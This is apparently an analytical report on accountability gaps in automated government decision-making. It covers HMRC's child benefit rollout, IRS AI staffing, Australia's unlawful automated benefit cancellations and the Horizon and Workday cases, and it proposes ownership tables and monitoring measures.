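HMRC planned to run the rollout with staff from its tax credits work, who had compliance experience. They were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. At a workshop in May 2025, operations, analysis and policy staff concluded that the PAYE check was too complicated for inexperienced people to do at the start, and moved it to the end of the process. Parents with a job in Britain would now lose their payments before HMRC looked at their employment records.

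The workshop also changed the letter for people who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area. HMRC had learned from the pilot that it needed more information about claimants' rights under Britain's withdrawal agreement with the European Union. The new letter had 14 pages and more than 70 questions. HMRC never tested it on claimants, and sent it to everyone who had flown to one of these countries, whatever their nationality.

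Nobody decided on the third change. The Home Office's matching covered the previous 12 months in the pilot but five years in the rollout. HMRC discovered this only after the rollout had begun. The share of claimants who matched was about the same as before, so HMRC could not tell from the figure it was watching that the period had changed. The longer period meant that the system could flag a parent for an absence that ended before the child was born.

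HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff had felt empowered to make such decisions at working level. An internal audit in December 2025 found that there was no senior responsible owner and no committee responsible for approving the move from pilot to routine work. Nobody had formally assessed the risk of removing the check or consulted HMRC's customer service specialists about the letters.

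A board chaired jointly by the Cabinet Office and the Treasury had reviewed the data-sharing arrangement. Its remit covered whether sharing the data was legal and secure, and left HMRC to run its own enquiries. HMRC did not tell the board about the changes it had planned in May, before final approval in July. The board therefore judged the programme by a pilot that HMRC had already decided not to repeat. The board has since introduced an annual check in which agencies must declare such changes.

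A senior responsible owner might have approved the same changes under the same pressure, but a simple calculation would have made that harder. HMRC received 40,537 matches for the rollout, and the PAYE check had removed 12 per cent of matches in the pilot. Without the check, HMRC could expect to stop payments to about 5,000 parents whose jobs appeared in its own records. An official who had to sign a document containing that number would at least have asked whether to wait for the experienced staff.

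### Five thousand new cases in a week

HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week from August 2025 and sped up in the middle of September.

| Week beginning | New enquiries | Calls from claimants per 100 open enquiries |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | 268 | 8 |
| 15 September | 1,438 | 4 |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 8 |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 13 |
| 6 October | 4,024 | 12 |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 13 |
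| 20 October | 5,240 | 13 |
| 27 October | 743 | 16 |

HMRC realised around the middle of October that it had to act, and stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month. The week in between was the busiest. If HMRC had paused after the week of 29 September, when the rate of calls had tripled in a fortnight, almost 13,900 families would not have received an enquiry over the next three weeks.

The warning is clearer in hindsight. HMRC expected more calls as the programme grew, the rate had briefly reached 10 in August when few cases were open, and complaints about child benefit as a whole did not rise. A call rate cannot show what has gone wrong, but a manager can use it to decide when to stop and read fifty of the calls, many of which would have come from people with jobs in Britain. HMRC could also have waited for the results of its first 2,000 enquiries before raising the pace, since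 claimants had a month to reply.

Some of the people whose child benefit HMRC suspended had never left the UK. *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, from The Detail, a news outlet that investigated the scheme with the Guardian, mentions a family who did not fly because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. Others flew out and returned by ferry or train, which the rollout's data did not cover. People in Northern Ireland could fly from Belfast, return through Dublin and cross a land border where nobody records travellers. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), reported that 744 (90 per cent) of the 826 claimants HMRC investigated in Northern Ireland were eligible.

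HMRC asked for evidence including bank statements, tickets, a letter from the child's school and a summary of medical records. Advice organisations, which might have warned HMRC that this was too much, knew little about the scheme. The Detail reports that there was only one online meeting, in January 2025, without minutes, and that an adviser wrote to HMRC in October to ask whether it was really checking claims against flight records.

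HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making. It said staff followed guidance in deciding whether to suspend each payment, and weighed the evidence before ending anyone's eligibility. If so, this was decision support, with a person involved in every case. But a temporary worker could follow the procedure correctly on every file and still suspend thousands of eligible parents, because the procedure no longer began with checking their employment records. Only someone in charge of the procedure could have corrected it.

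### Why 54 and 38 per cent are hard to compare

The National Audit Office estimated that 38 per cent of the matches HMRC investigated in the rollout were ineligible, compared with 54 per cent in the pilot. It counted everyone HMRC investigated, including those the PAYE check removed, because the check came before the enquiry in one stage and after it in the other.

| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
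|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by the PAYE check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

HMRC attributes the difference to its decision in October to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, without documents. The auditors agree that this probably made it easier to pass. The late PAYE check was also simpler than the original and gave claimants the benefit of the doubt. Both changes would let some ineligible people through, which would make the rollout look worse at finding them than it was. In the pilot, however, some eligible parents may have lost their benefit because they could not produce the required documents. The longer period of travel data also affected the rollout, by an unknown amount.

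Without the people whom the PAYE check removed, the rate is 61 per cent for the pilot and 49 per cent for the rollout. The gap shrinks from 16 percentage points to 12, so the missing check explains only part of it. The omission accounts for more of the harm, because most of the 5,327 families would have kept their payments throughout if HMRC had looked at its own records first.

Sources differ on how many families' payments HMRC wrongly suspended. A press statement from the National Audit Office refers to over 8,000 eligible claimants, while Marks gives about 14,400. The lower figure appears to leave out the people the PAYE check cleared, although they lost their payments just as suddenly.

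The error rate also changed considerably as HMRC closed cases. Marks reports that 8 per cent of closed cases were ineligible in December, 27 per cent in January, 41 per cent in February and 39 per cent by July. Eligible parents tended to reply quickly because they wanted their money back, whereas HMRC took longer to close the cases of people who were ineligible or did not reply. In January, when most closed cases were easy ones, he told the Treasury Committee that HMRC had wrongly suspended at least 71 per cent of the claims. By March he had lowered this figure to about 60 per cent, according to The Detail. A manager who looked only at closed cases in December might have scrapped the programme. Tracking each week's new cases until nearly all are closed gives a steadier figure, but it takes months.

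### Repairs, savings and a restart at fifty a week

HMRC began to fix the problem in late October. It ran a simplified PAYE check on every open case and automatically restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It also set up a dedicated team to answer calls, apologised, gave people four more weeks to reply and offered compensation to those who could show financial loss or distress. By the end of December, it had completed 93 per cent of the enquiries into people who proved eligible. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long the average family had waited for its money, because it did not hold the data. By April 2026, it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, or about £63 each. HMRC regards these figures as a sign of limited harm, but people had to complain and prove a loss to get anything.

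HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million before costs. It had originally forecast savings of £128 million in the first year, from more than twice as many ineligible claims, and £366 million over five years. HMRC told the auditors that it still expected broadly the same long-term savings, but by September Marks anticipated less than the roughly £350 million in the government's published plans. HMRC was due to revise the figure for the Autumn Budget of 2026. The estimated savings also don't account for some costs, including the time parents spent looking for documents and the staff who answered more than 22,500 calls.

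Enquiries restarted in March 2026 with a cap of 50 a week, which HMRC raised to 100 in the second half of April. HMRC again checked PAYE records first. Claimants had a month to reply before HMRC suspended payments, and then another month before it made a decision. They needed two kinds of evidence, where most had previously needed four. The travel data now covered ferries and trains, and HMRC excluded people from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland. A separate team checked the handling of every case.

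By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, and almost half of the closed cases were ineligible. Marks compares this with 39 per cent in the first rollout and concludes that the activity still finds many ineligible claims. But the new figure excludes people removed by the PAYE check, and on that basis the first rollout's rate was also about half. The restart has spared employed parents a suspension, but the results do not yet show that the other changes have improved case selection. The rate may rise as HMRC closes slower cases.

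HMRC may also have moved too fast. It must have opened well over 100 enquiries a week while most of the new cases were still undecided, because at 100 a week it would have opened fewer than 2,000 by late July. It has since ended the period of extra checks and made the programme routine. To make up for the lower savings, Marks proposes looking further back in the travel data, with safeguards for absences that ended before the claim began. Nobody noticed when the period was lengthened in 2025, but this time Marks has at least proposed the change openly.

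The PAYE check does not cover people who are self-employed or live on benefits, and The Detail reports that they make up the majority of cases. Their main protection is the month's warning. The Treasury Committee called HMRC's approach cavalier, and the Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) announces a further inquiry into how government should manage the risks of such trials. The auditors were less critical, and thought HMRC had been right to try the data and should not let the experience discourage it from trying other new methods.

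### More AI and fewer specialists at the IRS

While HMRC lacked experienced staff for one programme, the IRS was short of people to oversee AI across the whole agency. Between January and May 2025, its research and analytics division lost 63 employees who spent all or part of their time on AI, about a tenth of the division's staff. Most had designed, built or overseen AI projects. The team that helps the rest of the agency follow AI rules lost more than three-quarters of its staff, according to GAO. A separate technology team lost half its staff and paused or suspended support for 10 of its 11 projects. The procurement office, which other divisions rely on to manage their suppliers, lost over 40 per cent of its staff in May and June.

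Meanwhile, in July 2025, the deputy secretary of the Treasury, the IRS's parent department, announced a strategy to apply AI across its operations. In August the department's chief information officer told all its IT organisations to start using approved AI tools immediately. The IRS had not worked out which skills this would require. A hiring freeze prevented it from replacing the specialists who had left, so it relied on training the remaining staff.

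The IRS reduced its oversight of AI as its staff shrank. In March 2025 it suspended central reviews of AI projects because federal guidance was changing, and left each division to oversee its own. It also stopped checking the quality of entries in its AI inventory because it had too few people. A new policy in February 2026 brought back central reviews for high-impact uses only.

GAO found several bodies that oversaw individual AI uses but none that managed AI investments across the IRS. The inventory contained at least six tools for extracting data from paper tax forms, from different suppliers and in five divisions. Two divisions had each built a tool to find possible audit issues on the same form. Officials behind the newer tool said they might have saved time and money if they had known about the other. When the Treasury's chief information officer planned new tools for modernising old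 computer code, he did not ask the IRS's AI team whether it already had any such tools.

These findings concern capacity and coordination. They do not prove that the IRS has made more wrong decisions about taxpayers, because an agency can waste money on six similar tools even if they all work. But nobody at the IRS could compare the six, keep the best and switch off the others. The agency accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to assess the skills it needs and another to coordinate new projects between divisions.

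### Denmark cut staff before the system worked

Denmark's tax agency counted on savings from software before the software worked. The country merged its state and municipal tax offices into a single agency, SKAT, in 2005 and cut thousands of jobs over the following decade. The plan relied partly on new IT systems taking over the work. One of these, a common debt collection system called EFI, went live in 2013, years behind schedule. The government shut it down in September 2015 because it was collecting some debts unlawfully, including debts too old to enforce. By then SKAT had already let go many of the staff who used to collect debts by hand, so it had little to replace the system with.

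SKAT's other large failure involved too few checks of any kind. Danish companies withhold tax from the dividends they pay, and some foreign shareholders can claim it back. Between 2012 and 2015, SKAT paid out more than 12 billion kroner on claims it later concluded were false. Denmark's national audit office, Rigsrevisionen, found in 2016 that SKAT had paid refunds without checking that the claimants owned the shares or that companies had withheld the tax. SKAT's internal auditors had already warned about the weak controls.

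More staff or better software might have caught the false claims. A system that matched every refund claim with a record of tax withheld from that shareholder would have exposed the claims without one. Above all, though, SKAT lacked a manager who had to answer the auditors' warnings and had the power to stop the payments until somebody fixed the controls.

### Can technology make up for lost staff?

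Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told members of Congress in May 2025 that better IT and AI could improve tax collection even as the IRS shrank. His argument has some support. The IRS is developing tools to translate its old programs into modern languages, including a central system written in a 60-year-old language. With these tools, it expects to need fewer programmers with rare skills and to modernise years sooner. The Treasury's chief information officer also prefers ready-made commercial products to custom models, which he says cost more. If he is right, the IRS will need fewer people to build models, though it will still need some who can judge a supplier's claims.

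Some British evidence also supports the argument. The National Audit Office's *HMRC makes progress on tackling tax debt* (2026) warns that hiring ever more debt collectors would bring diminishing returns, because they would increasingly pursue small or hard-to-reach debts. It recommends making payment plans more automated. But the measures it credits with raising £10.7 billion since 2021, for £368 million of spending, included more staff and private collection agencies as well as better use of data, so they are weak evidence of what software could achieve with fewer people.

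Some AI creates value only if people act on its output, which is the strongest evidence against the Treasury's view. An IRS official told GAO that the agency might never deploy one model for ranking returns, because the programme might have no staff left to conduct the audits. With fewer auditors, there are also fewer audit results to train the next model on, so the software gets worse at choosing cases. Technology can more easily replace staff who answer simple questions or translate old code, because those tasks don't depend on auditors.

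To confirm the Treasury's claim, an agency would have to compare figures from before and after the cuts and show that it did at least as much work, reversed no larger a share of its decisions, and kept people waiting no longer for an answer. Revenue alone would prove little, since tax receipts rise with wages and prices whatever the tax office does. The IRS would struggle to make this comparison because it requires project teams to report a model's technical performance but not, for example, the hours of staff time it saves.

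Automation can replace much of an office's casework and still require more managerial oversight. Suppose software replaces 150 of an office's 200 clerks, each paid 60,000 a year, which saves 9 million a year. The office then hires 20 people at the same salary to test rules, track errors and manage suppliers. They cost 1.2 million a year, so the office still saves 7.8 million. In the earlier example, the matching rule for shared accounts produced 20,000 wrong flags a year. If each costs 60 to correct, the new team pays for itself by finding one such rule a year. An office that also cuts these 20 posts will report a larger saving but will have no staff who can check whether the figure is correct.

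## Assigning responsibility and closing accountability gaps

A team that tests rules can find a fault, but someone still needs to explain and put right the harm the fault has already caused. An accountability gap exists when nobody is required to do so. These gaps have different causes, so a remedy for one may do nothing about another. For example, a clearer letter to the person affected won't help if the office doesn't know how its supplier's software works.

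| What is missing | How it might look in a tax office | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| A decision | The law requires a judgement, but the software acts as soon as a clerk enters a fact | A step at which an official must make and record the judgement |
| A single author | A bank, a programmer, a lawyer and a manager each contributed to the error | A named post for each part of the work |
| Control by the person blamed | A caseworker with six minutes per file takes the blame for a wrong demand | Responsibility for whoever set the six minutes |
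| Knowledge inside the office | Only the supplier can explain the score | Contract terms on access and audit |
| Reasons for the person affected | The demand states an amount but not its basis | A duty to explain |
| Power in the reviewing body | An ombudsman finds the error but can only make recommendations | Power to suspend new decisions, or a deadline for the office's reply |

One failure can open several of these gaps at once, as happened in Australia after Parliament changed a single word.

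### From "must" to "may"

Australia pays income support to job seekers on condition that they meet requirements such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. Since 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework has set penalties for people who repeatedly fail to meet them. They lose one week's payment the first time and two weeks' the second. The third time, their payment stops, and they have to wait four weeks and apply again. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia, which runs the benefit offices, makes the payments and applies the penalties.

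Until April 2022, if an official found no reasonable excuse for the last of these failures, the payment "must" stop under the statute. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so that officials could spare someone who, for instance, missed a morning appointment but turned up the same afternoon. The software still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no excuse, and officials didn't consider whether cancellation was appropriate. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) concluded that both agencies had acted unlawfully. By July 2024, they had made 985 such cancellations, affecting 964 people.

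Australian law treats a decision made by the department's computer program as a decision of its Secretary, the department's most senior official, so the Secretary formally made these decisions. But neither the Secretary nor anyone else had made the judgement that the law now required. As in the Pintarich case, people received what looked like a decision although nobody had reached a conclusion.

Several teams could have noticed the problem. DEWR's policy staff assumed that the department's lawyers knew how the automated process worked. The lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the new wording, and did not consider how it would affect the software. In April 2021, Services Australia asked DEWR about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to discuss the bill. After a meeting, DEWR wrote that the bill would not change existing processes and that it understood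 Services Australia had found no effects on its own work. Services Australia could not give the Ombudsman any record of how it had reached that view.

The name for this difficulty, the problem of many hands, comes from the political scientist Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Thompson would judge each official by their own contribution and ask whether they acted knowingly and freely. Ignorance excuses an official only if they could not reasonably have been expected to find out. DEWR's lawyers have a weak excuse by this test, since they could have asked their colleagues how cancellations worked. Services Australia did ask, but then accepted an answer it should have checked. Under Thompson's approach, several people were each somewhat careless, but nobody's conduct seems as serious as the harm.

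DEWR had less excuse after September 2023, when outside lawyers raised the problem while advising on something else. It took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations in July. The Ombudsman thought the draft was enough to act on without delay, and that DEWR had passed the risk of being wrong to job seekers. DEWR did not tell his office until late November 2024. Another 45 people lost their payments automatically, under a related power, after the Secretary decided to pause cancellations.

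The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that 46 per cent of the people affected were First Nations people, who made up 16 per cent of those using the employment service. By December 2025 the agencies had repaid 604 people a total of $872,963.80, or about $1,445 each. That is roughly four weeks of the basic payment, so it can have covered little more than the money they had lost. The Ombudsman considered it unfair that people who wanted more had to find old records to prove the effects of the government's mistake.

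DEWR began inviting people to claim compensation in October 2026 under a scheme that also covers non-financial losses. It restarted two of the paused powers on 26 October, but the power behind the 985 cancellations remains paused until early 2027. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the department's Secretary, Simon Duggan, describes a new protocol that sets out what each agency must do when legislation changes, and cites a government commitment to involve people in key parts of the process. Officials already took part in every unlawful decision by judging the excuse, so involving people will help only if they consider whether to cancel the payment.

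### Blaming the person nearest the machine

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability when organisations delegate important work to computers. She and her co-authors restated them in 2022 (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues). The first is "many hands", meaning that so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The second is that developers can dismiss errors by treating bugs as unavoidable. The third is that people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and the fourth is that software companies own their products without accepting liability for them.

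Nissenbaum was concerned with whether anyone has to answer for a harm. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates this from the question of who must pay for it. The Robodebt settlement shows the difference, because the government paid hundreds of millions of dollars but no court decided whether officials had committed misfeasance.

When Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, showed a shortfall at a local post office, the British Post Office generally blamed the sub-postmaster who ran the branch, rather than the computer, and demanded that they make up the difference. It also prosecuted many sub-postmasters itself for theft, fraud or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices in cases involving Horizon.

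The law of evidence made these prosecutions easier. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement on the Law Commission's advice, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. The presumption saves time when nobody has a serious reason to doubt the computer. But a sub-postmaster who doubted Horizon needed records of its faults, which Fujitsu and the Post Office held.

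In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. Parliament quashed hundreds of Horizon-related convictions by statute in 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the legal presumption that computers work correctly. A modest reform would require anyone who relies on a computer record to disclose the system's known faults, so that the other side knows what to ask about, though this would not reveal unrecorded faults.

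The sub-postmasters were in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest an automated system takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* describes how operators of the Patriot missile system had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution and lacked the training to do it well.

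A caseworker who is given a score without reasons and has under six minutes per file is in a similar position. But people who work with a machine are sometimes fairly blamed. The Indian tax officer who cited three non-existent rulings, for example, could apparently have checked them in minutes. A fair inquiry would first check whether the job met the four conditions for effective review and, if it didn't, question the manager who designed the job.

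### Are clerks' records any better?

Defenders of automation can reply that clerks were often less accountable than software is. The head of the Dutch grants office who saw a student arrive by car probably put nothing in the file that a court could review. Software can store the records it used, the version of the rule it applied and the time of each decision.

Suppose an office discovers that its penalty rule was wrong for six months and that it issued 40,000 penalties in that time. With a complete log, an analyst can run all the cases through the corrected rule and find the wrong ones in a day. If clerks had decided the cases on paper, checking them at 15 minutes each would take 10,000 hours, or more than six staff-years, so the office would probably wait for people to complain.

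The recent cases partly support this reply. DEWR could count exactly how many of its cancellations were unlawful, and Britain's tax authority could restore thousands of child benefit payments automatically. Both tasks would have been difficult for an office that processed cases by hand.

Logs are less helpful when the law requires judgement. Rerunning the 985 Australian cancellations would not show which payments a conscientious official would have spared, because the process lacked that official's judgement. Logs also record what the software did, but not why someone chose the rule. In the Australian case, the most useful missing document was a note of what Services Australia concluded in April 2021, which a payment log could not have supplied. A record also does little for the accused if the accuser controls access to it, as in the Horizon case.

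Automation improves accountability for errors in facts and arithmetic, provided that the office keeps a log and lets outsiders use it. It helps less with design choices, which the office has to record separately. Accountability gaps can also arise without computers, as Thompson's 1980 description of the problem of many hands shows. Automation adds a further problem, because a system can keep making decisions for years after the legal reason for them has disappeared.

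### Who answers for a supplier's software?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and was rejected every time, often within minutes. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts that in February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. American employment law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley argued that Workday was such an agent.

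In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let claims of disparate impact continue. Disparate impact means that a practice puts a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. She reasoned that, on the facts Mobley alleged, Workday's software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, which went beyond mechanically applying the employers' criteria.

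Workday could object that it isn't the employers' agent, because an agent acts under someone else's control and employers can't see how Workday's software reaches a recommendation. Chang replies that control depends on having the right to direct an agent, even if the employer seldom uses it. An employer can end the contract, switch features off, audit the results and override a recommendation. Chang would not extend liability to a company that only supplies an unscored database. This limit is sensible, because a company that scores applicants does part of the ranking that the employer would otherwise do itself.

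No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. The case has moved on in stages:

- In May 2025, Judge Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a nationwide collective action, in which people have to opt in. Workday disclosed that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.
- In June 2026 she largely refused to dismiss the amended claims, according to Fellows (2026), in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*.
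- In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains their main argument, which is that Workday used the same screening system for all its customers, so one answer would settle the question for everyone.
- On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports that a hearing on the class action is due in March.

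Workday denies discriminating. It says that its software considers only the qualifications for a job, that it tests its products for bias, and that most customers have never used one of the three disputed features. If customers used the tools in very different ways, one trial may not be able to settle every claim. Workday also argues that the age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants against disparate impact, which could defeat the age claim. According to HR Dive, two federal appeals courts have read the law the same way.

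Mobley's case will not make suppliers answer for tax penalties even if he wins, because it depends on the wording of employment law. A tax office usually remains responsible to the taxpayer whatever software it buys, so it needs a contract that gives it access to what the supplier knows. The contract should give the office its own copy of the logs and of every version of the rules or model, and advance notice of any update. It should let the office and its outside auditors test the system with their own cases. It should also require the supplier to disclose known faults, explain individual results in court and hand over the records when the contract ends. The contract should extend these duties to subcontractors.

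These terms cost money, and a small office buying a standard product may have too little bargaining power to get them. A right to audit is little use if the office has nobody who can do one. The IRS officials who didn't know that their identity-checking supplier used AI would not have known what to test. Financial penalties in the contract give the supplier a reason to fix faults, but the money goes to the office, not to the person who received the wrong demand.

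### Reasons a person can use

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron pointed out that American law has one set of protections for individual decisions, such as notice and a hearing, and another for general rules, such as publication and public comment. A programmer who mistranslates a rule into code creates a new rule without publishing it, and a hearing about one person's case may never uncover the error. In Colorado, for example, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system.

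Citron proposed that systems keep an audit trail for each decision, and that officials who hear appeals explain in detail how much they relied on the computer. She also wanted agencies to test their software and open its code to scrutiny. Publishing the code would help experts find wrong rules, but a claimant needs to know which rule the system applied in their case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this problem in Australia, where letters about penalties did not sufficiently explain the decision.

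In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union set a useful standard for explaining automated decisions in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, and the customer asked how the assessment worked. The court held that people in this position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Sending them a complex formula does not meet this requirement, but showing how far different data would have changed the result may.

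A tax office could explain a penalty in two sentences: "Your bank reported 900 in interest and you declared 450. If the two figures had matched, we would not have charged this part of the penalty." A taxpayer who shares the account with a sister would see at once what evidence to send. An explanation of how the model weighs 250 features would be much longer and less helpful.

The judgment also covers trade secrets, which suppliers often cite as a reason for refusing to explain decisions. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests. But the right to an explanation is less secure in taxation, because EU law lets member states restrict it by statute to protect their tax interests. A tax office may also argue that a person made the decision, and then the court's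 reasoning might not apply. Even with a good explanation, a taxpayer who was wrongly penalized still needs someone who can cancel the penalty.

### Registers, and reviewers who can only recommend

Some governments publish registers of their algorithms so that outsiders can hold them to account. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined how well one Dutch city's register does this. The register listed 18 systems in use. The researchers chose Avola, which applies coded welfare rules to help caseworkers decide whether people qualify for benefits. They consulted eight people from the city administration, the municipal ombudsman's office and civil society groups.

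The register listed assessments of Avola's effects on data protection and fundamental rights, but the entry for each was just "Yes", with no details of who had carried it out or what the findings were. City staff let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment. Under the question about how the city measured errors, someone had written that they were too marginal to quantify. The city was not tracking errors, so it could hardly have known this. Complaints go to the caseworker responsible for the case, and possibly nobody adds them up.

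This was a small study of one system, but Rotterdam's court of auditors had similar doubts and found it unclear whom that city's register was meant to inform. Welfare claimants are unlikely to look up a rule engine before filling in a form. Registers are more useful to journalists, ombudsmen and campaign groups. They can also improve the office itself, because staff must find out which systems they have and what the risks are before they can fill in an entry. De Troya and colleagues cite earlier research that calls this a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". An entry would be more useful if it named the responsible post and gave the date of the last assessment, the number of decisions and the share that the office later reversed.

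Information alone can't make an office act, and many reviewing bodies can't either. The Australian Ombudsman investigated thoroughly and published his findings, but he could only recommend changes. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025) accepted the recommendations that concerned the department and described some as a shared responsibility with Services Australia. That may be accurate, but the original error happened because responsibility was shared without being divided.

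Parliament had limited success in requiring safeguards. The 2022 Act that changed "must" to "may" also required the Secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework covering matters such as fairness, privacy and freedom from bias, but it set no deadline. The department drafted a framework, then held it back after the Robodebt inquiry so that it would fit with future rules for the whole government. It was still a draft after a public consultation in September 2026. The Ombudsman pointed out that the Secretary could have issued a framework and revised it later.

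A government could let a reviewing body suspend an automated process. This might stop a system that mostly pays people correctly, so the power should cover only new penalties, cancellations and demands, and any suspension should lapse after a few weeks unless a court extends it. A weaker power would give the office running the process 14 days to stop it or publish reasons for continuing. If DEWR had also had to tell the Ombudsman about the draft advice, this would have forced it to defend its choice in public soon after receiving that advice.

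### A penalty of 138

The remaining remedy is to name the people who must answer for the system. Britain's child benefit programme had no senior responsible owner when staff removed its most important check, and naming one would have given them someone to ask. Naming someone is not enough to ensure that the work is done. The Australian Secretary was legally responsible for every cancellation, but two teams below each assumed that the other had considered the software. An owner also needs the authority to delay a launch or stop the system, or they will only take the blame for failures they couldn't prevent.

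Suppose the tax office adds a 20 per cent penalty whenever it raises a taxpayer's bill by more than 500. The taxpayer with the shared bank account, whose bill rose by 690, automatically receives a penalty of 138. The office has assigned responsibility as follows.

| Part | Who answers, and for what | To whom | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Head of data matching, for attributing income to the right person | Senior responsible owner; data protection authority | The owner cuts off the data source; the authority can order changes |
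| Rule | Head of penalty law, for keeping the code in line with the statute | Senior responsible owner; tribunal | The owner withdraws the rule; the tribunal cancels the penalty |
| Threshold | Senior responsible owner, for the limit of 500 and the number of people it affects | Head of the tax office; parliamentary committee | Public criticism; loss of the post |
| Review | Review manager, for giving caseworkers enough time, information and authority | Senior responsible owner | Penalties stop until the conditions improve; a poor appraisal |
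| Letter | Head of correspondence, for stating the reasons and how to object | Ombudsman; tribunal | The office sends a new letter and restarts the deadline |
| Correction | Head of appeals, for repaying this taxpayer and finding others with the same error | Tribunal; ombudsman | The office pays interest and compensation from its own budget |
| Shutdown | Senior responsible owner, or a named deputy, for stopping new penalties once there is evidence of a serious fault | Head of the tax office; parliamentary committee | A written explanation of any delay; removal from the post |

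The caseworker answers to the review manager, but only for how they used the time and information they had. A supplier answers to the office under its contract and should have a named contact for each part it provides. The table lists posts instead of people because officials change jobs. Each new holder should sign for the post and receive a list of known faults, so that nobody can later blame a predecessor for them.

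Every line of accountability should ultimately lead to someone outside the office. If the head of data matching answered only to the owner, and the owner only to the head of the office, they could all agree to excuse one another's mistakes. The tribunal and the ombudsman get involved only if people complain, so the head of appeals must look for others affected by the same error.

The correction row matters because the tax and the penalty may be recorded in separate computer systems. If the tribunal cancels the 690 and nobody is responsible for connecting the two systems, the 138 penalty could stay on the taxpayer's account and start to attract interest, although the tax behind it no longer exists.

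Officials who expect to lose their jobs over a mistake have a reason to hide it. The office should therefore reserve its most severe sanctions for concealing a fault or failing to act on it, and treat promptly reported errors much more leniently. Officials can repair an error only once they know about it, and the person who made it is often best placed to tell them, so this leniency is justified even if outsiders find it too forgiving.

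The table also needs a default for when someone fails to act. Suppose parliament changes the penalty law from "must" to "may". Before the change takes effect, the head of penalty law has to sign a statement that the software complies with the new wording. Without that signature, the software stops issuing penalties on the day the law changes. If Australia had used this default, either the misunderstanding between the policy staff and the lawyers would have come to light in 2022 or the cancellations would have stopped.

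## Monitoring, independent audit and the decision to stop

A signed statement that the software complies with the law describes the system only as it was on the day of signing. Afterwards, employers change their payroll software, a supplier updates the model, and people move into kinds of work that the training data hardly covered. The office may change nothing and still send out more wrong demands each month. It has to keep measuring results after launch to notice this, and somebody needs the power to stop the system if the results are bad.

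### Seven measures and how they mislead

Any of the usual measures can look good for a bad reason.

| Measure | Bad reason for a good figure | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | The office raised the threshold and now misses more | Count missed cases at the same threshold |
| Missed cases | Nobody examines returns that the system did not flag | Examine some at random |
| Reversals on appeal | People gave up, or did not know they could appeal | Re-examine demands that nobody appealed |
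| Time to correct an error | The clock starts when an official opens the case | Start it when the person first objects |
| Differences between groups | The office compares only one kind of error | Compare false positives, missed cases and precision |
| Complaints | People do not know that the system flagged them | Ring a random sample of those affected |
| Override rate | Reviewers accept whatever the screen proposes, through automation bias | Plant files with known errors |

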